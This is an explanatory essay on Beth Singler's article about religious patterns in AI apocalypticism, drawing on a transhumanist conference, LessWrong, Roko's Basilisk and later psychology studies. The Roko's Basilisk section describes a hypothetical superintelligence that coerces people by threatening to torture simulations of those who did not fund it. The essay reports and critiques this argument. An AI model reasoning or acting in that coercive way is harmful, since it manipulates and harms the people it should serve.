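# Beth Singler on existential hope and despair in AI apocalypticism and transhumanism

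## What does Singler's article argue, and what does it build on?

AI apocalypticism is the expectation that artificial intelligence (AI) will soon end the world as people know it, either by freeing humans from suffering and death or by dominating and perhaps destroying them. It interests scholars of religion because many of its believers are atheists, yet the future they describe resembles Jewish and Christian accounts of the last days. In March 2019 the anthropologist Beth Singler published an article on it in *Zygon*, a journal of religion and science.

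Singler argues that secular groups who imagine a future with AI repeat religious patterns of salvation and doom, and that anxiety about the present underlies both their hopeful and their frightening visions. Her cases are a transhumanist conference at a British university and the online forum LessWrong. At the conference, people expected superiority, mastery of the planet and a good life for humans, an expectation she calls existential hope. On the forum, and in online talk about AI more widely, she found people expecting inferiority, domination and a bad life, which she calls existential despair. In her view, the hopeful are anxious too, because their hopes are "predicated on concern with the current situation". Someone who longs for a world without pain or death is already deeply dissatisfied with this one.

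Singler describes herself on her website, *AI and Us*, as a social and digital anthropologist. She is now Assistant Professor in Digital Religion(s) at the University of Zurich. When she researched the article, she worked at the Faraday Institute for Science and Religion in Cambridge on a project about human identity in an age of nearly human machines.

### Apocalypse, transhumanism and the singularity

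Most English speakers now use "apocalypse" to mean a catastrophe that ends the world, or at least civilisation. The word comes from the Greek *apokalypsis*, meaning revelation or disclosure, which appears at the start of the last book of the New Testament. CDAMM, an online dictionary of apocalyptic and millenarian movements, traces how the meaning changed. Scholars use the term for a type of ancient writing in which a person receives a message, often in symbols, from a divine or otherworldly source. Such writing may foretell the judgement of the wicked and the salvation of the world. Later writers used the word for upheaval without any revelation. John Swinton wrote in 1894 of "prophecies of approaching apocalypse", and in 1940 an American magazine described Washington as preoccupied with "the threat of apocalypse across the Atlantic".

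The older sense includes hope. Ancient Jewish and Christian writers expected God to defeat the powers that made good people suffer and to set up a kingdom free from evil, so the end was good news for anyone who counted as righteous. Singler adds that the good news often covers only a select minority, whom the speakers themselves define. Her argument depends on this older sense, because without it a cheerful conference about abolishing pain would not count as apocalyptic.

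Transhumanism is a movement to overcome human limits such as ageing, suffering and death through technology. Singler takes her definition from Max More, one of its main thinkers, who favours technologies that would eliminate ageing and greatly enhance people's intellectual, physical and psychological capacities. His definition also includes studying the dangers of these technologies. AI is only one such technology, and the groups Singler writes about often discuss it together with nanotechnology, biotechnology and cognitive science. The sociologist William Sims Bainbridge, himself a transhumanist, calls this combination the NBIC convergence.

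Many transhumanists also expect a singularity, a point at which technological progress, driven by machine intelligence, transforms the world in ways no one can predict. The name comes from cosmology, where it refers to the point in a black hole at which spacetime curves infinitely and the laws of physics no longer apply. The history in CDAMM's *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism* begins in 1958, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about ever faster progress and an approaching "essential singularity". In the 1960s Irving John Good proposed a mechanism, the intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines, which design better ones still. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, predicted in 1993 that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive by 2030. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has suggested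 2045 for the singularity itself.

Optimists expect the singularity to bring immortality and a golden age, while pessimists expect its machines to make humans obsolete or wipe them out. In a note, Singler treats the singularity as a hopeful apocalypse that leads to a utopian and almost unimaginable future.

### Geraci's Apocalyptic AI

Singler takes the religious pattern from Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion then at Manhattan College in New York. He gave the name Apocalyptic AI to popular writing on AI and robotics that follows the structure of Jewish and Christian apocalypses. He mainly studies *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999) by the roboticist Hans Moravec, and Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), and compares them with ancient works such as Revelation, 4 Ezra and 2 Baruch.

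In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) identified three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: alienation within the world, desire for a heavenly new world, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies. He also found all three in the robotics books. Geraci and Robinson (2019) added a fourth element, a dualism, to the start of this list in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, written for the issue of *Zygon* that contains Singler's article.

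The dualism contrasts mind with body, machine with biology, and software with hardware. In this dualism, mind, machine and knowledge are good, while body, biology and ignorance are bad. Ancient apocalyptic writers divided good from evil and considered the present world evil.

Being on the wrong side leads to alienation. The ancient writers felt alienated from a world in which evil powers made good people suffer, while Moravec and Kurzweil feel alienated from their own bodies. They complain that people learn slowly, forget quickly and have only a few decades to think, as Geraci (2010) summarizes it in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*. Moravec regards the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" as the worst aspect of personal death.

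The two roboticists' heaven is a new world of computation rather than the purified kingdom of God that Jews and Christians looked for. Transcendently intelligent machines inhabit this world, which spreads until the cosmos becomes an enormous thinking computer. Moravec calls this the Mind Fire, and Kurzweil writes of the universe waking up. Geraci thinks the timetables are also similar. In Christian tradition, Jesus reigns for a thousand years before the earth's final destruction and the creation of the New Jerusalem. Moravec also expects a period of ease on earth, a "comfortable tribalism" that Geraci likens to the Garden of Eden, before the departure from biological life.

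Humans cannot enter either world as they are. In the ancient texts, sin taints them, and God gives them glorified, angelic bodies in which to live for ever. In the robotics books, they enter by uploading, which means copying a mind from the brain into a machine, where it can run as software and copy itself. Moravec and Kurzweil hold that a person's identity lies in a neural pattern and not in a particular body, so they consider the copy as good as the original. They conclude that a powerful enough computer could also resurrect the dead by simulating them in sufficient detail.

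Nearly all these authors reject God and put evolution in his place. Kurzweil proposes a Law of Accelerating Returns, under which orderly systems such as human culture progress exponentially. The regular growth in computing power is one instance of this law. In his account, the singularity is as inevitable as the divine plan. Singler relies on this substitution, agreeing with Geraci that the secular stories make the same sort of promises as the religious ones, with evolution or technological determinism in place of a deity.

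Geraci writes that the belief in uploading results from apocalyptic ideas that pervade Western culture. The likeness alone doesn't prove this, since people who dislike the thought of dying could come to wish for immortality without the Book of Revelation. His best evidence is a comparison with Japan, where writers on robotics have had a different religious story to draw on. In Shinto, the indigenous Japanese religion, sacred power is found in both natural and manufactured things, and in the early days of industrial robotics Shinto priests performed rituals when factories introduced robots. Geraci later looked at India and found little resembling Apocalyptic AI in the late twentieth and early twenty-first centuries. If the idea came simply from engineering or the fear of death, one would expect it to appear more evenly across cultures.

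Still, two countries are a small sample, and Geraci says the Japanese case needs much more data. He also concedes that no one could have predicted mind uploading from studying ancient Christianity. The pattern also fits some authors better than others. Kevin Warwick, an engineer whom Geraci includes, expects people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies, so the fourth part of the pattern seems to fit him poorly.

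Ali (2019) raises a different objection in *“White Crisis” and/as “Existential Risk,” or the Entangled Apocalypticism of Artificial Intelligence*, published in the same issue of *Zygon*. Ali accepts Geraci's account of the dualism but criticizes him for writing of "our traditionally religious concerns" as though everyone shared them, and for leaving out race and colonial history. Ali points out that the people who hold these ideas are mostly white, male and Western, and suggests that talk of existential risk works as a strategy, perhaps a merely rhetorical one, for preserving white dominance while others contest it. Singler's head count at the conference and the 2016 survey of LessWrong's members that she cites both support the demographic point. The claim about strategy is much harder to support, since a group's make-up does not show the purpose of its members' warnings.

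### From a marquee in Bedford to the article

Singler quotes Geraci's summary of early Christian hopes, in which God intervenes in history, makes a perfect world and raises the righteous in new bodies. She then looks for equivalents among living people, rather than working through Geraci's four parts one by one. At the conference, she found that the NBIC convergence took the place of God's intervention, and posthuman bodies took the place of the new bodies of the righteous.

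Singler adds fieldwork among such people and attention to what they feel. Geraci had also done fieldwork. He visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, where many told him that they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims, and he ran a survey in which 30 percent of robotics enthusiasts had read at least one Apocalyptic AI book. For his 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI*, he also interviewed AI researchers and devotees of the online world Second Life. But his argument starts from famous authors and follows their ideas into magazines, government reports and Singularity University, the school Kurzweil helped to found in California, while Singler starts with the audience: students on rows of chairs and forum members arguing under blog posts.

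Geraci also discusses emotion, writing that the limits of the body cause despair among the writers he studies. Singler turns this remark into a method, an "anthropology of anxiety", and applies it both to people who fear the machines and to those who expect machines to save them. Including the fearful is probably her largest departure from Geraci, whose account centres on Moravec and Kurzweil, both of whom promoted an optimistic view of the future.

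The article grew out of a keynote lecture that Singler gave in April 2018 at the *Conference on Artificial Intelligence and the Apocalypse* in Bedford, England. The host was the Centre for the Critical Study of Apocalyptic and Millenarian Movements (CenSAMM), which owed its existence to one such movement, the Panacea Society. Mabel Barltrop and three followers, who believed she was the daughter of God, founded the society in 1919. Its members believed that the Garden of Eden had been in Bedford. The last member died in 2012, leaving a charitable trust with considerable property, and the centre was established in 2015. It held its events in a marquee on the society's lawn.

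Geraci gave the first day's keynote, on India, and Singler gave the second day's, "Mind in the Wrong Place". Her abstract covers fear, the uncanny and the difference between prophecy and prediction. It does not mention the hopeful transhumanists, who take up about half of the published case material.

### Two meanings of existential hope

Singler uses "existential" to mean "concerned with existence" and sets aside the philosophy of existentialism. She quotes a Cambridge research centre's definition of existential risk as a risk to the existence of the whole human species. Philosophers who work on such risks usually want a broader definition, and two of them had already given "existential hope" a technical meaning while looking for one.

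Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) begin *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, a short report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, with a simple definition of an existential catastrophe as an event that ends the existence of our descendants. They then imagine a totalitarian regime that controls the earth for thousands of years, with no chance of escape, until a supervolcano kills everyone. Under the simple definition, the eruption is the catastrophe, although most of the harm came with the regime. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition handles this case better because it also covers the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential. But suppose there is a slight chance of escape. If people do escape, the loss was not permanent, so the regime might not count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, even though it is the kind of event people should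 try to prevent.

They respond by defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the total value of all possible futures, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a free future is worth 100, an endless tyranny is worth 0, and humanity is initially certain to be free. If a regime then takes power and has only a 1 in 100 chance of ever falling, expected value drops from 100 to 1. Losing that last chance would be a second catastrophe, because the drop from 1 to 0 would destroy all the value that was left. If the regime falls instead, expected value rises from 1 to 100.

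Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an upward leap of that size an existential eucatastrophe, after J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in fairy tales. Existential hope is the chance of such an event. They suggest that at least one has probably already happened on earth, the origin of life, which may have made the planet's expected future far more valuable. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves later treated the eucatastrophe as the natural inverse of existential catastrophe and asked how useful the notion would be in practice.

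Singler does not cite the Oxford report, and she uses "existential hope" differently. She means an expectation that an anthropologist can hear people voice in a lecture room, while Cotton-Barratt and Ord mean an objective probability. Their existential hope can therefore be high even when everyone is miserable, and transhumanists' confidence does not raise it unless their plans would work. They also leave "value" open, as whatever people care about and want in the world, whereas the hope Singler describes always involves technology that remakes human beings. A posthuman future would count as a eucatastrophe in the Oxford sense only if it were much better than what people could otherwise expect.

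Cotton-Barratt and Ord pair hope with risk, and observe that some people already try to avert particular threats while others try to prepare the world for whatever comes. Singler instead pairs hope with despair and looks for the anxiety in both.

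## What did Singler observe among transhumanists and on LessWrong?

Singler gathered her evidence mainly by participant observation, in which a researcher joins a group and watches what its members say and do. She took part in discussions at the conference, but mostly "lurked" on LessWrong, reading threads without posting. Because the conference was not fully public, she anonymized its speakers, location and organizing society to limit possible harm. She also withheld the names of people who posted online, except for Eliezer Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder, who publishes on AI under his own name and is the public face of a research organisation. These precautions are reasonable, but readers have to rely on her notes because they cannot ask the speakers whether she understood them correctly.

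The conference took place in March 2016, during the match in which AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol. Singler's research project had begun the month before.

### The conference

A philosophical society founded by undergraduates ran the two-day event. Its Facebook group had 681 members, but Singler put the active membership closer to 60, and 50 to 60 people came on the busier second day. She counted about four men for every woman. Most attendees were young white men studying philosophy, science or engineering, and the organisers and main speakers were all white European men. They met in an oak-panelled room hung with portraits of eminent men from the university's past.

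The society hoped to find, through rational enquiry, one metaethical rule that could guide all other ethical decisions. Its founder opened by asking what the good is and what people should do with the NBIC technologies. A later speaker, whom Singler calls E, led a separate transhumanist organisation and saw "a strong ethical imperative to eliminate unpleasant experiences in sentient beings". E acknowledged that Buddhists had long had a similar aim, but he thought technology offered a new way to achieve it. He believed that natural selection had left humans greedy and discontented, and that engineers could recalibrate their "hedonic tendencies" so that people would be happier from birth.

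The audience asked about free will and brought up Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, in which a drug called soma keeps the lower classes content. Everyone agreed that Huxley's world was a dystopia, but E replied that his own was a utopia. He argued that low moods go with subordination and defeat, so happier citizens would be more active and power in society would shift. Huxley's society was stagnant, he said, but people with a higher hedonic set point (the level of happiness a person tends to return to) would respond to more of the world around them and want to explore it.

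This reply works only if low mood helps to keep people subordinate. If subordination causes the low mood instead, a government could cheer everyone up and keep all its power, which is roughly what happens in the novel. The reply also doesn't settle the worry about free will, since someone else would have to make the change before a child was born.

The speakers then discussed what such people would be like. Humans who had escaped suffering and death and adapted to life in space, whom they called posthuman, might no longer be recognisably human. The speakers treated Earth as disposable and did not discuss the effects of overpopulation on it. Singler notes that other transhumanists disagree. Bainbridge, for example, argues that humanity must leave because it has already treated the planet as disposable. E urged his listeners to act quickly and "not just be writing articles in journals". Singler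 sees this vision of the future as the hope in her phrase "existential hope", and E's call to action as one of the things that make it resemble prophecy.

Singler raised the religious comparison most directly in a session on the society's aims. The organisers grouped people by how much they already knew, and Singler joined the complete newcomers, although she had studied these ideas before. She suggested to the group that the society's search for the ultimate ground of "the good" sounded like religious talk of a deity who underlies existence and morality, but they strongly denied it.

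Singler still concludes that transhumanists draw on religious language, "perhaps unconsciously". She may be right, but if the borrowing is unconscious, whether members agree or deny it does little to test it. Philosophers have also looked for a single foundation for ethics without bringing in God, and one of these, John Stuart Mill's principle of utility, is much closer to what E was saying than any creed is. The promise of new bodies and a life beyond death is better evidence for Singler's view, because it matches specific parts of the template she takes from Geraci.

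AI plays a small part in her account of the conference. The speakers she describes talked about happiness, evolution and space, with AI as one of several technologies that might help. AlphaGo's victory came up because one speaker had won a bet with another academic about when a program would beat a leading Go player. The conference is therefore better evidence of what one small group of transhumanists hoped for than of what people hope for from AI.

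### From frightened tweets to LessWrong

Singler found despair about AI mostly online. In October 2018, Boston Dynamics released a video of its humanoid robot Atlas leaping over obstacles, and people on Twitter responded within hours or days with alarm, much of it joking. Singler identifies three patterns in such responses: short, fearful comments about the future, references to science fiction, and memes. Two of the tweets she quotes mention Skynet, the AI that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films. In another, the writer recalls a video of a man attacking a Boston Dynamics robot with a hockey stick and suggests that he enter witness protection.

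The tweets show that the patterns exist, but not how common they are. Singler does not describe a sampling method or count how many people were impressed, amused or bored by the same video. She acknowledges that some tweets may be parody, and it's hard to tell from a joke about Skynet how worried its author was. Fearing a robot that can jump is also different from fearing a machine that outthinks everyone.

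LessWrong members wrote at much greater length. The site's stated aim is "refining the art of human rationality", and members post essays and argue about them in comment threads. Singler therefore adds a fourth element, philosophical rhetoric, which she found dominated their discussions of the distant future. Members regularly discussed AI safety. Yudkowsky worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, on "Friendly AI", a superintelligence whose goals fit human values.

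Singler relies on a 2016 survey to describe the membership. The average age was 28, and 84.2 percent of those who answered the question about religion held no religious views. Only 29.9 percent came from families without religion, so most had probably met religious ideas at home. She reports 2,021 people assigned male at birth, 393 assigned female and 662 as "none", but those 662 had skipped the question, so her figures understate the share of men. Among people who answered it, 83.5 percent were male.

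The survey covered a wider group than LessWrong's active members. Its organiser aimed it at the LessWrong "diaspora", including readers who had moved to other blogs. Only 13.4 percent of those who answered a question about LessWrong read it regularly, while 63.7 percent regularly read the blog *Slate Star Codex*.

### Roko's Basilisk

Singler's main example of despair is a July 2010 post by a LessWrong member called Roko. Readers later named his argument Roko's Basilisk, after the mythical reptile that kills with a glance, because just hearing it was supposed to put a person in danger. LessWrong's article *Roko's basilisk* traces the argument to a puzzle about cooperation.

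In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets $10 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets $15 and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does. Under causal decision theory, agents judge a choice only by what it will cause, so they should defect even against an exact copy of themselves. But two copies will make the same choice, so they get $1 each instead of $10. Yudkowsky had proposed an alternative, timeless decision theory, in which agents account for this connection between their choices. They can then cooperate, provided that each knows the other reasons in the same way.

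Roko noticed that the same connection might let a future agent threaten someone in the present. Suppose Bob is a program that will run in the future, and he will do things Alice likes if she leaves him a large sum of money now, and things she dislikes if she doesn't. If Alice knows Bob's code and is certain that he will exist, she seems to have a reason to pay, even though Bob can't do anything yet. People on LessWrong call this kind of influence acausal.

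Roko then replaced Bob with a superintelligent AI that followed humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's term for a goal based on what people really want, with room for moral progress. Such an AI would do so much good that it would want to exist as soon as possible. It might therefore have committed itself to punishing people who knew about existential risks but did not give all their disposable income to reducing them. It would particularly target those who had thought about this argument, because they could best model the AI and so feel the threat. In Singler's version, the punishment is much worse, because the AI could use future technology to simulate people who died long before it existed and torment them for ever.

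Other members soon found a basic flaw. Once the AI exists, torturing people for past decisions uses up resources and gains it nothing. Timeless decision theory allows agents to keep promises that no longer benefit them, and so perhaps to carry out threats of this kind, but both sides would need very detailed knowledge of each other. Without it, the AI would do better to let people believe in the threat and never carry it out. A sensible person could also adopt a policy of refusing all blackmail, which would leave the AI with no reason to try it.

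Singler presents the Basilisk as a reason to help create the AI, as many journalists have. She writes that people on LessWrong had the option of working towards "the creation of the very being that threatens them". But Roko, who described that being, thought the argument showed that nobody should build an AI with that goal. When another member remarked that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute's gates rather than donations, Roko answered that he was on the side of the mob.

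### The ban and its aftermath

According to Singler, about four hours after the post appeared, Yudkowsky ordered members to stop discussing it. He also deleted the post. In the message she quotes, he wrote that the original version had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". Singler calls the response to the post a strong example of existential despair. But there is little evidence from the time that the post caused harm. Roko mentioned one person at the institute who had terrible nightmares, and Yudkowsky did not say how many readers he meant.

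Yudkowsky said on Reddit in 2014 that he had never believed Roko's scenario would work. He was shocked that Roko, thinking he had found an idea that could get people tortured, had immediately published it. He also feared that someone might repair the argument, and he thought no one would benefit from reading it. By then he considered his angry reply foolish.

His comments from 2010 mostly support this. He doubted that anyone knew enough about a future AI to be blackmailed by it, but he also wrote that Roko had potentially given superintelligences "an increased motive to do extremely evil things". So he was taking some version of the danger seriously, and Singler has reason to see anxiety in the ban. It is much less clear that the whole community shared that anxiety.

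That question was hard to answer because members could not explain their views on their own site during the ban, which lasted about five years. RationalWiki, a website critical of LessWrong, became the main source. LessWrong's article blames an anonymous RationalWiki editor for inferring from the ban that members believed the argument. A 2021 version of RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* is more careful, acknowledging that neither LessWrong nor Yudkowsky advocates the Basilisk but maintaining that some members take it "quite seriously". On LessWrong, a member replying in *Where can I read about the Roko's Basilisk drama?* (2022) complained that RationalWiki had ranked so high in Google's results that every journalist who wrote about the community brought up the story. Yudkowsky was partly to blame because he had censored the alternative to RationalWiki's account, as another member pointed out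 in *Today's xkcd*, a discussion of a webcomic that mentioned the Basilisk.

Singler's 2019 article cites RationalWiki on LessWrong and the Basilisk, and quotes Yudkowsky's 2010 message. It omits his later explanation. She knew about that explanation, since she had listed the Reddit comment and LessWrong's article in the references of an earlier paper.

The 2016 survey she uses for members' age and religion also had a section on the Basilisk. Of the 1,469 people who judged the argument, 75 (5.1 percent) thought it was correct, 339 (23.1 percent) accepted it but thought its conclusions did not apply for other reasons, and 1,055 (71.8 percent) rejected it. The 75 may be an overcount, because eight of them said elsewhere that they had heard of the Basilisk but did not know what it was.

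More people had feared the Basilisk than believed in it. In the survey, 8.8 percent said they had felt anxiety about it at some point, and another 11.8 percent said they had, but only because they worried about everything. The worry was usually brief. A separate question asked about people's longest spell of worry, and of the 804 who reported any, 711 said it lasted an hour or less and 13 said a month or more. When they took the survey, 94.5 percent were not worried at all. These answers are rough, since far more people reported a spell of worry than reported anxiety, and badly frightened people might have skipped the questions. Anxiety about the Basilisk was more common among people with anxiety disorders, and especially among those with obsessive-compulsive disorder.

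These figures are strong evidence that the Basilisk was not typical of how LessWrong members felt about AI. But a few people do seem to have suffered from it. A March 2026 version of Wikipedia's *Roko's basilisk* reports that the leader of the Zizians, a small group with roots in the rationalist community, believed the Basilisk was real.

Singler also describes the Basilisk's influence outside LessWrong. The musician Grimes put a character called "Rococo Basilisk" in a 2015 music video, and knowledge of the idea reportedly brought her together with Elon Musk. In a 2018 Twitter exchange, someone wrote that they would choose not to have children if such an AI were going to make every child suffer. Singler takes this as evidence that the Basilisk affects people's decisions about their lives, but the remark is conditional and does not show that its author expected this to happen.

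### Pascal's wager, indulgences and tithes

Singler first wrote about the Basilisk as a subject for implicit religion, the study of religious patterns in things that people consider secular. She announced a conference paper on it in *Don't read this post* (2016), on her website, and published an article called *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?* in 2017. The title refers to the seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal, who argued that belief in God is the safer bet because a believer who is wrong loses little, while an unbeliever who is wrong may lose eternity. In Last Word on Nothing's *Who’s Afraid of Roko’s Basilisk?*, a popular article that draws the same comparison, Singler says it is interesting that an explicitly secular community is adopting religious narratives. Some members had noticed the likeness too, and joked that they had first heard of the Basilisk in Sunday school.

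In both Pascal's wager and Roko's Basilisk, an enormous punishment is supposed to outweigh doubts about whether it will ever come. But whether Pascal's God exists doesn't depend on what people bet, while the Basilisk can exist only if someone builds it. People who haven't heard of the Basilisk are also safe from it, which is why Yudkowsky tried to suppress the post, whereas Christian missionaries want everyone to hear about God. Singler's 2017 article refers to the thought experiment's "debt" to religious argument, which is harder to establish than a resemblance. Roko used the prisoner's dilemma to reach his threat, but Pascal did not need it. In her 2016 announcement, Singler said that she would not debate whether the Basilisk was logical or valid, so she did not offer the comparison as a refutation.

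After the Basilisk became famous, critics accused its promoters of using fear to raise funds for MIRI. Singler suggests that some might compare such donations to indulgences, the remissions of punishment for sin that Christians once bought from pardoners. The survey supports the link between fear and donations only weakly. People who thought the argument correct were about twice as likely as others to donate to MIRI, but so were people who had merely worried about it at some point. Believers gave $6,601 in all, about 5 percent of the total, which roughly matched their share of respondents. The survey's analyst suspected that people who could worry about the Basilisk were likely to worry about AI in general and to donate for that reason. He also warned that a single dishonest answer could distort the figures.

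Effective altruism, which overlaps with LessWrong, is a movement whose members try to use their resources to help others as much as possible. People who take its giving pledge promise at least ten percent of their income, until they retire or die, to whichever organisations can use it best. Singler calls this "a form of secular tithing" that begins with a verbal ritual. The pledge isn't legally binding, though members can choose to have their giving checked each year, and the movement's literature mentions helpful peer pressure. The public promise of a tenth of income resembles a tithe, but the money has no fixed recipient, and a person can keep the pledge by giving all the money to poor people abroad and none to work on AI.

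Singler goes on to say that effective altruists who expect a superintelligence to be the best source of human flourishing would find it "eminently logical" to fund its creation. That may be true of anyone who expects this, but it is a poor description of donors who worry about AI, since they give money to make it safe. Her own 2016 post described MIRI as working towards an AI with strictly human values. Funding safety was easier to confuse with funding creation in MIRI's case, because MIRI wanted to develop a friendly superintelligence and so was in some sense trying to create one. Even so, Roko's AI would punish people who had failed to pay for reducing existential risk, and Roko expected the threat to increase donations for that purpose.

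## How does the article explain hope and despair about AI?

Singler seeks an explanation that covers both the students who looked forward to posthuman happiness and the readers who were frightened by a thought experiment. Her method, which she calls an anthropology of anxiety, is to notice incidents of fear, describe the forms they take, and trace the culture that shapes them. For example, she sorted people's alarm in tweets about the Atlas robot into patterns and traced some of it to the *Terminator* films.

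Singler first turns to Sigmund Freud to explain the sources of anxiety. Freud thought that suffering threatens people from three directions: their own decaying bodies, the destructive forces of the outside world, and their relations with other people. Each has a counterpart in talk about AI. Transhumanists want to escape aging bodies, other people fear AI as an outside force that nobody can control, and a sentient superintelligence would be another being to get along with. Singler doesn't commit to Freud's theory, which is wise, because almost any fear would fit one of his three categories.

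She also quotes a definition from cross-cultural psychiatry of anxiety as "the capacity to imagine pain and not merely to recollect pain". This fits fears of a robot uprising, which nobody has experienced. Psychiatrists have found that some fears make sense only within a particular way of life. In Japan, they recognise *taijin kyofusho*, a disorder in which people fear dealing with others. The Druze, a religious community found mainly in Syria, believe in reincarnation, and a Druze child who fears water may say he drowned in a stream in an earlier life. Singler compares people who look for signs of past lives with people who look for signs of the future in the present.

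But the child might have feared water anyway, and his religion might only have given him a way to explain it. The *Terminator* films may likewise give people words for a fear without causing it. Singler's method is good at tracing those words, but to explain the fear, she needs a reason why AI in particular would disturb people.

### Mind out of place

The anthropologist Mary Douglas argued in 1966 that dirt is "matter out of place". Soil counts as dirt on a dinner plate but not in a flower bed. What counts as dirt depends on how a society sorts things, and whatever doesn't fit its categories can seem dangerous or taboo. Singler applies this idea to minds, proposing that people become anxious when they perceive a mind where they do not expect one, such as in a machine.

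She connects this with the uncanny valley, the roboticist Masahiro Mori's idea that robots become more likeable as they look more human, until they look almost human and seem eerie. Her own idea also applies to objects without a human face. In *Here’s a fantastic new piece from James at The Verge*, Singler (2022) shared an article in which she said that people treat objects as possible beings long before they look as lifelike as Ameca, a humanoid robot. She added that Shinto and Buddhist traditions are more open about this impulse, though it is also deeply rooted in the West. If she is right, people who expect to find spirits in objects should be less anxious about apparent minds in machines.

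Singler adds the idea of liminality, from the study of ritual. Arnold van Gennep divided rites of passage into separation, transition and return, and called the middle stage liminal, from the Latin for threshold. An initiate at that stage is no longer a child but not yet an adult. Victor Turner developed the idea, and scholars now also apply it to beings that fall between categories, such as centaurs and ghosts. Singler considers AI liminal partly because it seems to fall between thing and person, and partly because the technology keeps changing, so people's ideas about it cannot settle. She also uses the philosopher Julia Kristeva's concept of the abject, which is whatever "disturbs identity, system, order". The best-known example is a corpse, which is the person and yet no longer the person.

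Singler applies these ideas to Roko's Basilisk. It is a mind out of place because people perceive a mind where no machine exists, and it is liminal because it belongs to the future yet seems to threaten people now. She also traces the despair to the abject, but doesn't say which border the Basilisk disturbs. It could be the border between a person's own thoughts and someone else's will, since the Basilisk can threaten people only through their own reasoning about it.

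Beings that cross categories can inspire affection or reverence as well as fear. Children love talking animals, and Douglas herself described how the Lele, a people in the Congo, revered the pangolin, a scaly, tree-climbing mammal that fitted none of their categories. This might help Singler explain hope as well as despair, but it also means that being out of place cannot explain why one person dreads AI and another looks forward to it.

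### Prophecy as moral commentary

Singler treats visions of the AI future as prophecy. In her sense, prophets predict the future, but they also criticise how people live now and call on them to act, either to prevent a disaster or to bring about a better world. When Kurzweil says that people who upload their brains to the cloud will be funnier, sexier and better at music, he implies that people today fall short. The conference speaker E likewise complained about human greed and called for action. Singler adds that people may find it reassuring to know where history is heading, even if the destination is terrible. She compares this to conspiracy theories, with AI as the hidden master.

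Singler therefore declines to judge a prophecy by whether it comes true. One of her examples is the Millerites, American Christians who expected Jesus to return in the 1840s and whose movement fractured when he did not. Someone who recorded only the failure would miss what the Millerites thought was wrong with their society. In *Deus in Machina*, a later Farsight interview, she calls her position "methodologically agnostic".

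This is normal practice for an anthropologist, who can learn what a prayer means to people without deciding whether God hears it. It becomes a problem when she moves from describing a fear to explaining it. A full explanation of why people in a valley fear a flood has to mention whether the river is rising. Singler came close to this point in the abstract of her 2018 lecture, which CenSAMM published, where she suggests that perceiving a mind in the wrong place may be "a precautionary survival mechanism". In that case, some of the anxiety could be useful.

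### Does anxiety explain hope?

Singler argues that the hopeful are anxious too. As evidence, she notes that the conference speakers contrasted the future they imagined with present problems, and that E spoke of an urgent need to end suffering.

But everyone who wants to improve something thinks it could be better. A surgeon looking for a safer operation or someone buying a softer mattress need not be anxious. E wanted to end the suffering of all sentient beings, which sounds at least as much like compassion as anxiety. By the definition Singler quotes, anxiety involves imagining pain, but E mostly talked about pain that already exists. If every dissatisfaction counts as anxiety, Singler's claim is true of nearly everyone and can't explain why these students turned to transhumanism rather than to medicine or politics.

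Researchers could test a narrower claim by asking whether transhumanists worry more about illness and death than similar students who are not transhumanists, and whether people's hopes for technology rise with their worries. Singler had no such comparison group. Anxiety could plausibly explain the transhumanists' hope, but so could compassion or ambition.

### Feelings, independence and competence

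The idea of "mind out of place" is easier to test. It would be weakened if people perceived minds in machines and stayed calm, or feared machines in which they perceived no mind. Psychologists help with this by dividing mind into agency, such as planning and self-control, and experience, such as pain and pleasure. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a system can seem competent without having any feelings.

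In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of independence and feeling separately. In two experiments, they described Corion, an imaginary AI assistant, to a total of 2,192 American adults, using every combination of the two traits. In one description, a cool breeze entered the room and Corion switched itself on, then decided to read about wind instead of doing calculations. In another, the breeze gave Corion intense pleasure. Descriptions of feeling had a much larger effect than descriptions of independence on how much mind people perceived in Corion, but no detectable effect on how harmful they thought AI was. Descriptions of independence slightly raised perceived harm, accounting for about 1 percent of the variation in one experiment and 0.3 percent in the other.

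Perceived harm did rise in an earlier experiment that mentioned only feeling. Pauketat and colleagues suspect that people assumed a machine with feelings would also act on its own. This evidence suggests that people feel threatened by the possibility of a machine acting on its own, whether or not it feels anything. That counts against the simplest version of Singler's idea, that people will fear a machine more if they perceive more of a mind in it.

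Singler has more support on eeriness, though, which a question about harm does not measure. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* (Jang, Lee and Song, 2026) reviews experiments in which people found a computer more unnerving after reading that it could feel hunger and fear than after reading only that it could plan. It also cites a later analysis of many studies, which found that such descriptions made almost no difference when people could see the machine.

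In their own experiment, 193 students had a short scripted session with an AI counsellor that looked either like a machine or like a human. The counsellor disclosed its own feelings not at all, a little, or deeply. With the machine-like counsellor, the average rating of intimacy rose from 3.25 to 4.21 when it disclosed a little, then fell to 3.45 when it disclosed deeply. With the human-like counsellor, the rating kept rising, from 2.90 to 3.35 to 4.11. The effect of disclosure therefore depended on whether the counsellor looked like a machine or a human, as Singler would expect. But the students only felt less close to the machine, which is much milder than dread.

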